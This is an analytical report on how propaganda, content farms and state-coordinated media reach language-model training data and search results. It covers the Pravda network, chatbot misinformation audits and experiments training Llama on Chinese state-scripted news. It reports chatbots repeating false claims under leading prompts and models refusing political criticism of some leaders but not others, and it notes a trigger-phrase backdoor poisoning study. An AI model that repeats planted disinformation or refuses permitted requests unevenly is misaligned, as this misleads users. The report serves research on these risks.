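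More exact figures come from neighboring genres. One producer of AI-generated videos told Fortune (2025) that his network brought in roughly $40,000 to $60,000 a month, with operating costs of about $6,500. Videos as long as six hours cost as little as $60 to make. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim man in Pakistan who earned around $1,500 a month from one Facebook page of Islamophobic AI videos for British audiences. His case suggests that content is a poor guide to a producer's motives. Typical earnings may be far lower than these, since journalists tend to find the successful operators and one of the channels DFRLab examined had 13 subscribers.

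Not all of these videos favor China. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* documents AI-generated videos in which invented diplomats praise Taiwan at the United Nations, and the creators that Rebelo and Alphonso studied cheered for India. Because the videos favor different countries, the effects of training a model on all of them might partly cancel out when it describes which country is ahead. The videos could still teach it to treat world politics as a contest.

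Written content farms matter more for text training, because a crawler can collect their pages directly. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (November 2026) covered a Belgian-Dutch investigation into over 750 Facebook pages that spread AI-generated stories to audiences including Belgians. The wider operation, which appeared to be Vietnamese, also ran websites. The investigation shows that written content farms exist, but not that any of them publish stories about AI.

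### The Build American AI campaign

*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that draws on WIRED's reporting, describes the Build American AI campaign in more detail. In April 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. It looked for influencers with left-leaning audiences. The brief came from Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to a political fundraising group supported by major figures in the US technology industry. Viewers would not have learned who was paying for the videos. The brief included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended with the influencer declaring herself "Team USA" in the AI race. IBTimes UK reports that the campaign also encouraged influencers to raise risks to data privacy and national security.

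The brief and the price don't show how many influencers accepted. The price of $5,000 per video suggests that the sponsors wanted reach and trust more than volume. At that price, the 4,500 videos ASPI counted in Shadow Play would cost $22.5 million, an expensive way to put text into training data.

### The race frame in official and corporate writing

Companies and officials openly make the same appeal to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.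 One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch for government funding.

The frame has since become common in lobbying. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Companies have also used the frame to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

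Government documents also describe an AI race. The first line of the AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the commission's evidence "threadbare". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

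Statements like these probably reach training data more easily than a content farm's videos, because they are already text and journalists quote them in reputable articles. Critics also repeat the phrase "AI race" while arguing against it, so a simple count of the phrase would mix believers with skeptics. Some of the promotion also appears on respected sites. In an early example, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the AI contest to the space race.

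Transformer has interests of its own. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two think tanks that its article credits with shaping the Biden administration's China policy. The public statements it quotes are easy to check, but its suggestion that companies' interests drove the policy is harder to establish. Transformer also accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race.

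### Is the race real?

People who disagree about whether there is an AI race often mean different things by "race". The broad meaning is that the United States and China are each trying to outdo the other in a technology that both consider strategic. The narrower meaning is that both are trying to reach AGI first because they believe that whoever does will dominate the world.

There is good evidence that the United States and China are, broadly, in an AI race. China has had a national AI plan since 2017, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalating cycle of American controls and Chinese responses that could eventually reach flash points such as the Taiwan Strait. The controls appear to hurt Chinese AI companies. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman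 of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was chip bans and never money. Even *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned about the dangers of race rhetoric, accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy.

There is an argument for taking the narrow race seriously even if China isn't racing yet. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, a small lead could become decisive before the other side catches up, so a government that waited for proof that its rival was racing might act too late. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see the importance of AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring paths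 towards it. This is a reasonable case for preparing, but much weaker support for the claim that China's government is already racing all-out.

The skeptics mostly attack that second claim. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, University of Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also wrote a 2026 book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. Chinese policymakers tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, whereas people who expect a decisive advantage treat it more like a nuclear weapon. This fits Brookings' argument that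 Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI.

Transformer's most persuasive evidence is that China's government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably need. Such a move would be expensive and hard to hide. But China has fewer advanced chips to centralize, so it might want to race and be unable to. The article also compares Zhipu, which raised about $2 billion in total, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This difference in resources likewise isn't enough to establish what Chinese developers are trying to do.

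A Lawfare article objects to calling AI competition a race, because it has no finish line and rivals copy new knowledge so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. The nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and people still found the word useful. The point about copying is stronger, because a lead matters little if it lasts only a few months. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development could reply that a few months might be enough.

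The skeptical sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites his work.

There is therefore good evidence that the two countries are competing intensely, but a model that presents a Chinese sprint to AGI as established fact overstates the evidence.

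### From views to training text

The large view counts for these video networks are a poor guide to how much text could reach a language model, because views add no text to the web. A crawler that reached a video's page would mostly find a title and a description, and the spoken argument would enter a text dataset only if someone transcribed it.

The view counts aren't reliable measures of audience. ASPI saw signs of real viewers in the comments but couldn't rule out artificial inflation. DFRLab's total of over 1.8 billion views covers the channels' whole lifetimes, and more than half of it comes from one channel. Some of the channels existed for years before their apparent conversion into content farms in 2025, so part of the total may belong to older, unrelated videos. Maldita.es found operators who replaced a video but kept its link, date and views. In one case, footage of men in a field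 replaced a fake Mearsheimer clip about explosions in Iran.

The number of separately worded texts would be a better measure. Neylan and colleagues found that Facebook pages and dubious news blogs shared many of the videos. The stories are more likely to enter a crawl through the blogs. The channels generate slightly different versions of each story, so if the blogs reproduce them as text, some versions could remain after duplicates are removed.

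As a rough estimate, suppose someone transcribed all 4,500 Shadow Play videos, each script ran to 1,500 words, and all of them passed the filters. The scripts would total about 6.75 million words, or 9 million tokens, which is about 1.5 parts per million of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's.

The scripts' share of the text about US–China competition may affect a model's answers on that subject more than their small share of the whole mix does. If one token in 10,000 of the mix concerned the subject, the scripts would make up 1.5% of the relevant text. If one in 100,000 did, they would make up 15%. Both token frequencies are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that every video is relevant, which may overstate the scripts' share. That share depends heavily on how much other writing about the subject is in the mix, which none of the investigations measured.

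They also didn't measure what share of AI-race text in training data comes from low-credibility sources, and nobody could work it out from their counts of channels, videos and views. Li and colleagues measured the share of state media in FineWeb, but that figure can't be used instead because it covers every subject and state media aren't the same as low-credibility sources.

Researchers could measure the share of unreliable writing in an open training dataset. They would find the pages about AI competition, look up each site's reliability rating, and weight each page by how often it appears in training. Site ratings would get some cases wrong. The sponsored article in The Atlantic would count as reliable, a new content farm might have no rating, and every video page would share youtube.com's rating. The researchers would also need to check the claims in a sample of pages by hand.

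Distinctive false claims could help trace the influence of unreliable text. Reputable outlets are unlikely to have reported that China made a one-nanometer chip without lithography, except to debunk the claim. So a model that repeated it as fact would be stronger evidence of low-credibility training data than a model that called AI development a race.

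## The Pravda network: from web archive to chatbot

The Pravda network is the best-documented case of a content farm that may be publishing for language models to read. It spreads many distinctive false claims, so researchers can look for them in web archives and chatbots' answers. Its most common subject has been the war in Ukraine, not AI. But the same crawlers, filters and search tools would handle a fake story about Chinese chips, so Pravda's record gives some idea of how far such a story could spread.

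### Millions of articles, few readers

Pravda's operators republish posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels rather than writing their own, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

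The network is often described as having about 150 sites and publishing 3.6 million articles in 2024. The number of articles is a rough extrapolation from early 2025 data. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled the average up to 97 sites and a full year. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, but 1,112 came from a single Serbian-language site, so another sample could have given a very different total. The estimate is probably too low, because the sample didn't include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. By November 2026, CheckFirst had collected over 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages. That averages more than 3 million a year even if the collection goes back to April 2022, the earliest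 launch date that researchers give.

Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) puts one English-language Pravda site's audience at 955 unique visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The sites have no search function, scroll unreliably and contain obvious machine translation. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably intended for web crawlers, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence language models.

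The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project also suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or to make claims more believable by showing them to people in several places. The sites could also be badly designed just because the operators spent little on them.

Evidence of intent is more direct for a different Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, fake think tanks and about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the reference sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them. So some Russian operators want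 to influence language models, whether or not Pravda's are among them.

### Two audits, two very different rates

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true (the "innocent" prompt), asked for details as if it were true (the "leading" prompt), and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation (the "malign" prompt). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

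Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claims. At least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers therefore had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which may explain many of the missing links. But a chatbot could also have found the claim at the outlet that Pravda copied, or accepted the premise of a loaded question. The 33% figure measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had published, whether or not Pravda was the cause.

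Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and three covered widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five imitated obscure Pravda stories, such as one about the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each chatbot answered every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total.

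Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Of the 30 other answers with a Pravda link, ten described reports as conflicting, and only one identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

The chatbots usually repeated themselves, so these 416 answers contain less information than 416 independent answers would. All 34 Pravda links came from five combinations of a question and a chatbot. Copilot, for example, linked to Pravda all eight times it was asked whether an official in Ukraine's Defense Ministry had stolen $46 million. There were only 13 different questions, so replacing a few of them could have changed the 8% considerably.

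### Why the rates differ

The most obvious difference is in how the prompts were phrased. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or tried to elicit misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues only asked whether claims were true. To answer "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" correctly, a chatbot has to reject the premise, and six of the ten chatbots didn't. Ukraine's president hadn't banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in the country. NewsGuard reported a single rate for all three styles of prompt, so its results don't show how often neutral questions led to false answers.

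*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) varied the phrasing of its questions while keeping the rest of the design the same. It put neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. This suggests that phrasing can roughly double the rate, although the audit counted sources rather than false claims. Only two links in the 300 answers went to Pravda.

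Phrasing can't explain everything, because chatbots also did badly on some neutral questions in NewsGuard's audit. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said they had. Scoring also matters, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

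The search results available to chatbots may also have changed between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues ran theirs about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, which explained why several of the claims were false. By then, a chatbot that searched for one of the five reused questions could have found NewsGuard's debunking. If so, part of the fall from 33% to 5% was due to NewsGuard's own report.

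InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
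|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions, some about well-covered topics | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, as relayed by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| NewsGuard | Neutral, leading and malign prompts | Repeating a false claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70–71% |

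These rates are better read as measures of how chatbots handle particular kinds of question. They don't show how often ordinary users encounter Russian disinformation. To estimate that, researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people ask, which AI companies have and mostly don't share.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to Pravda because of data voids, not successful grooming. Their three questions about well-covered topics produced no Pravda links, which appeared only for narrow claims that reputable outlets had barely covered. If Pravda had influenced chatbots more broadly, the researchers would expect its links across all kinds of question.

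The two explanations are compatible in practice. A network that translates millions of posts will often have the only page on an obscure claim, whether or not its operators were looking for gaps. Alyukov and colleagues respond that an operation designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin news regardless of what Western media cover. That is some evidence that the operators are not deliberately filling voids, though users get the same answer either way.

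The absence of links also doesn't rule out influence through training. A model that had learned a false claim during pretraining might repeat it without linking to Pravda. Gemini's 14 false answers are consistent with this, but they could equally have been guesses or come from other sites.

If the data void explanation is right, clickbait about AI should most affect chatbots' search-based answers when the question is about a narrow claim. Reputable outlets have written a great deal about whether China is ahead in AI, so a chatbot that searches for an answer should find plenty of better pages. It would find far fewer on whether a particular Chinese laboratory has made a one-nanometer chip without a lithography machine. The framing of AI as a race can reach chatbots' answers even without a data void, since reputable articles use it too.

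### Citations and paywalls

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that a different kind of data void can form when reliable reporting exists but chatbots can't access it. In October and November 2025, its researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and told them to cite sources each time. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers.

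Much of that figure depends on Al Jazeera, which the models cited 52% of the time. FDD counts it as state-aligned because Qatar's government funds it and members of the ruling family run it. For a reader who puts Al Jazeera in a different category from Pravda, the 57% is of little use and the figures for particular outlets are more informative. Pravda and TASS, a Russian state news agency, appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, appeared in answers to 20% of questions about Taiwan and the same share of those with a pro-Taiwan slant.

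The Ukraine result seems to conflict with the finding that broad questions drew no Pravda links, since Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, a widely covered topic. One possible reason is that several of FDD's questions concerned events of that day or month, when few outlets may have had the newest figures. Even a widely covered topic can have a data void for the latest news.

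FDD blames differences in access, since many leading newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media are usually free to read. It cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching pages to answer questions. This fits the robots.txt figures for reputable and unreliable sites, and access is probably part of the explanation. But FDD didn't compare free and paywalled outlets of similar size and quality, so it can't say how much access matters. Free access also helps good sources. The two that the models cited most were Wikipedia and the US Congress's website, Congress.gov.

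Wikipedia can pass on unreliable material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia pages often cited Pravda sites. A chatbot that avoided those sites could still repeat one of their claims from a Wikipedia article, and filtering Pravda's domains out of the training data would not remove that article.

A citation doesn't show that a model's answer agrees with the source. FDD found that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza while linking to articles that gave figures of 70% and 81%. Counting links also doesn't measure how much a model changes its answer because of who published a claim.

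### Search or training?

The strongest evidence that Pravda articles reach chatbots is for web search. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, about the alleged burning of the Trump effigy. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, on March 6, so the chatbot almost certainly retrieved the article online rather than drawing on its training data.

FDD found another sign that search matters when it repeated its questions through the API, the interface for software developers. Pravda appeared roughly a fifth as often as in the ordinary chat products, and Al Jazeera's share of Gaza questions fell from 70% to 45%. FDD couldn't explain the difference, and slightly different models may have contributed. If the cause was the search tools, companies could remove many of these citations without retraining their models.

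Blocking Pravda's domains is an obvious but incomplete way to do that. The operators keep adding domains, and NewsGuard points out that the outlets they copy would still be available. Training is harder to study because a model doesn't link to the pages it learned from.

### What the crawler collected

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) searched Common Crawl for propaganda and counted the archived pages from Pravda's English-language site. There were 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site contributed to the increase by publishing a sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find every page.

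DFRLab expects this material to "almost certainly skew" models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone doesn't support such a strong prediction. A monthly release of Common Crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only one in 50,000 of its pages, and a smaller share of the whole archive. Their share of the text about a narrow subject could be much higher, but the audit didn't measure it.

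Filtering would reduce the number further. The American Sunlight Project found identical articles on sites aimed at different countries, and removing duplicates would eliminate most of the extra copies but not translations. The risk may therefore be greater in languages with less text on the web, where the same number of articles makes up a larger share of the total.

The audit also showed that a site's design affects whether its text reaches the archive. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that passes off state media content as independent news, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a program. Common Crawl doesn't run such programs, so it archived these pages without their text. DFRLab found no article text in any that it checked. Some press releases on Glassbridge's sites did reach the archive because the sites published them as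 ordinary text.

### What a model could recite

DFRLab then tested whether archived propaganda had reached Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The researchers gave the model the opening of an article and let it continue. They used a base model because post-training teaches assistants to answer questions rather than continue a text, which can hide what they have memorized.

The model continued a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article promoted the false claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, one of several signs that models memorize Chinese state media.

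Llama couldn't recite articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived pages aren't necessarily used in training. That is true in general, since Meta does its own filtering, but this test can't establish it. Models memorize only a small part of what they train on, so Llama could have learned from those pages without being able to recite them.

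The test provides almost no evidence about Pravda itself. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and most Pravda articles appeared later. RT is a large broadcaster whose articles other sites often copy, so its success is weak evidence of how a little-read network would do. A better test would use a newer base model and a random sample of Pravda articles, and would compare original posts that Pravda copied with similar posts it didn't. If the model recognized both kinds of post equally well, Pravda's copying would have added little.

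Even perfect recall of an article wouldn't show that a model believes it. A model can complete the RT story because it recognizes the text and, when asked, still say that the laboratories didn't exist. The researchers tested only recall, so their results help show whether text gets into training, but not whether it changes a model's stated beliefs.

DFRLab supports its warning with a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to compromise a model. The study tested a narrow planted response to a specific trigger phrase, so it doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's overall slant on Ukraine, China or AI.

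At least one developer has removed Pravda's domains from its training data without waiting for better evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which covers 34 European languages. The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including accurate ones. Training the same model with and without those documents would show whether the propaganda changed its answers and what else the model lost when they were deleted.

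## Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) tests whether propaganda in training data changes a model's answers to ordinary questions. In the third of its six studies, the researchers trained a model on Chinese state media and compared its answers before and after.

The study tracked two collections of state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news.

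### Copies across the Chinese web

The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers broke every document into runs of five consecutive words and compared documents by their cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² · √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the number of times run *i* appears in each document. Two documents of equal length that share a fifth of their runs score 0.2, provided no run repeats. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

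More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Among documents about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

When the researchers searched for state text and Chinese-language Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found about 12 times as many matches for state text. The paper also gives a figure of about 41 times, but that exaggerates the difference because it counts state text wherever someone copied it and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

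Only 12.2% of the matches were on known government or news sites, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included official outlets such as Xinhua, the state news agency, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matches shared only some passages with the scripts. The researchers think that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet, and that this probably explains more of the matches than crawlers visiting the newspapers that must print the scripts.

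A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore remove only about an eighth of the matching documents. The real share on such sites is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers' list was incomplete. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, because CulturaX's developers had already done that. But a document can match without agreeing with the wording it shares. It could be a critic's article that quotes an official speech at length, or a company's page about machinery that includes a paragraph of party language.

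### Finishing the phrase

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized state text. The researchers used lasso regression, which picks out the most predictive features, to find 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web pages. They also found a similar number of phrases that best marked the other pages. Many of the state phrases are political slogans, and many of the others are copyright notices and disclaimers.

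Each model was given the first ten words of a phrase and had to complete it. Its continuation was scored by edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn it into the real ending, divided by the length of the longer text. A score below 0.4 counted as memorized, so a 20-character ending could have seven wrong characters and still count. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A stricter threshold of 0.2 roughly halved the rates.

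Slogans might just be easy to guess. To check this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each opening, a measure of how unpredictable its ending is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of occurrences that continue with ending *i*. Entropy is zero if an opening always has the same ending. That was true of 44% of the ordinary openings but only about 6% of the state ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

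This makes guessing unlikely, but a model could still have learned a slogan from the machinery company's page rather than from a newspaper. A second test used longer passages. The researchers took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three sentences from each and gave the models the first half. They recorded 50 successful completions, 26 of them by Claude 3 Opus, covering 37 different passages. The success rate was very low, but three sentences of news copy are much stronger evidence of exposure to whole articles than a slogan is.

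One of Claude's passages was about AI. It came from a 2018 Xinhua report, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), on a meeting of China's Politburo, the party's top leadership. Claude left out a clause about whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution, but reproduced most of the rest, including instructions to strengthen leadership and plan well. Elsewhere in the report, Xi describes AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. So at least one official text that presents AI as a contest was very probably in the training data of a leading American model. This does not show whether the text affected anything Claude wrote about AI.

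### Training a model on scripted news

The third study used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

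They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training in English. Each copy then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favorable to China.

Waight and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the answers of a model given extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted news articles nearly 80% of the time. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, the figure would have been about half. Other state-controlled news also made answers more favorable, but by less, and general Chinese text had the smallest effect.

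The comparison between the first two sets matters most, because training on any Chinese newspaper would give a model new vocabulary and a more official tone. Both sets came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so the gap between them is evidence that the scripting itself has an effect. However, the topic categories were broad, with labels such as "local politics", so the scripted articles might still have covered more flattering events.

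The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable to China, not by how much, so a model whose answers were all slightly more favorable would score 100%. Some changes were large. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 training examples, the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy, the one trained on other state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on general web text still called it an autocracy. GPT-4o also rated each answer without comparing it with the original model's, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

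This is good evidence that state propaganda can change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how much propaganda that takes in practice. The new articles came last in training, and recent examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. The model had also been trained on little Chinese text, so it had few other Chinese texts about Xi Jinping to draw on. In ordinary pretraining, developers would mix the articles with a vast amount of other text. The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one model but doesn't resolve the problem of training order. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese.

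The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese and less to Korean. In that order, these languages share fewer and fewer word fragments with simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. Answers in English also shifted, but less than those in simplified Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar material, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and the next two studies tested this.

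### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered political questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favorable answer without knowing which had come from the Chinese-language question. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when it was about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about other countries.

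The results behind that second average vary. In a larger version of the test, with language models as judges and 828 questions about six countries, the answers to Chinese prompts were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea too, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain, so the models are probably not just more polite in Chinese. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favorable 68.8% of the time with Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% with the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with GPT-4o.

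The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. The researchers also found that when Chinese-language users raised political subjects with ChatGPT, about half wanted it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. If people publish some of those essays, a model's slant could return to the web as text with no visible link to a government.

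The gap between languages has several possible causes besides state-coordinated media. Censorship removes criticism from Chinese websites, and many people in China may write favorably about their government without a script. In the third study, even general Chinese text made the model more favorable to China. Developers could also have introduced some of the difference in post-training. The gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of state-scripted text than as a measure of it. It also doesn't show which answer is more accurate.

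Refusals can also give a model's output a pro-government slant. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes tests of ten models by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those concerning freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick refused one request about Xi and mentioned that criticism of government leaders could be illegal in China. A model could learn about Chinese law from accurate reporting and refuse for that reason. Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

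### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, which makes it easier to link text in that language to one country's media. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favor its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest media, the local-language answers were either similar to the English ones or slightly more critical of the government.

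Media control is a strong explanation for the correlation across countries, but other causes are possible. Models might write vaguer answers in languages they know poorly, and a vague answer about a dictator could look favorable next to a specific one in English. But when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern didn't appear. The original correlation also held when they replaced English with Spanish or, for three of the four models, Chinese as the language of comparison. The study can't separate the effect of propaganda from that of missing criticism.

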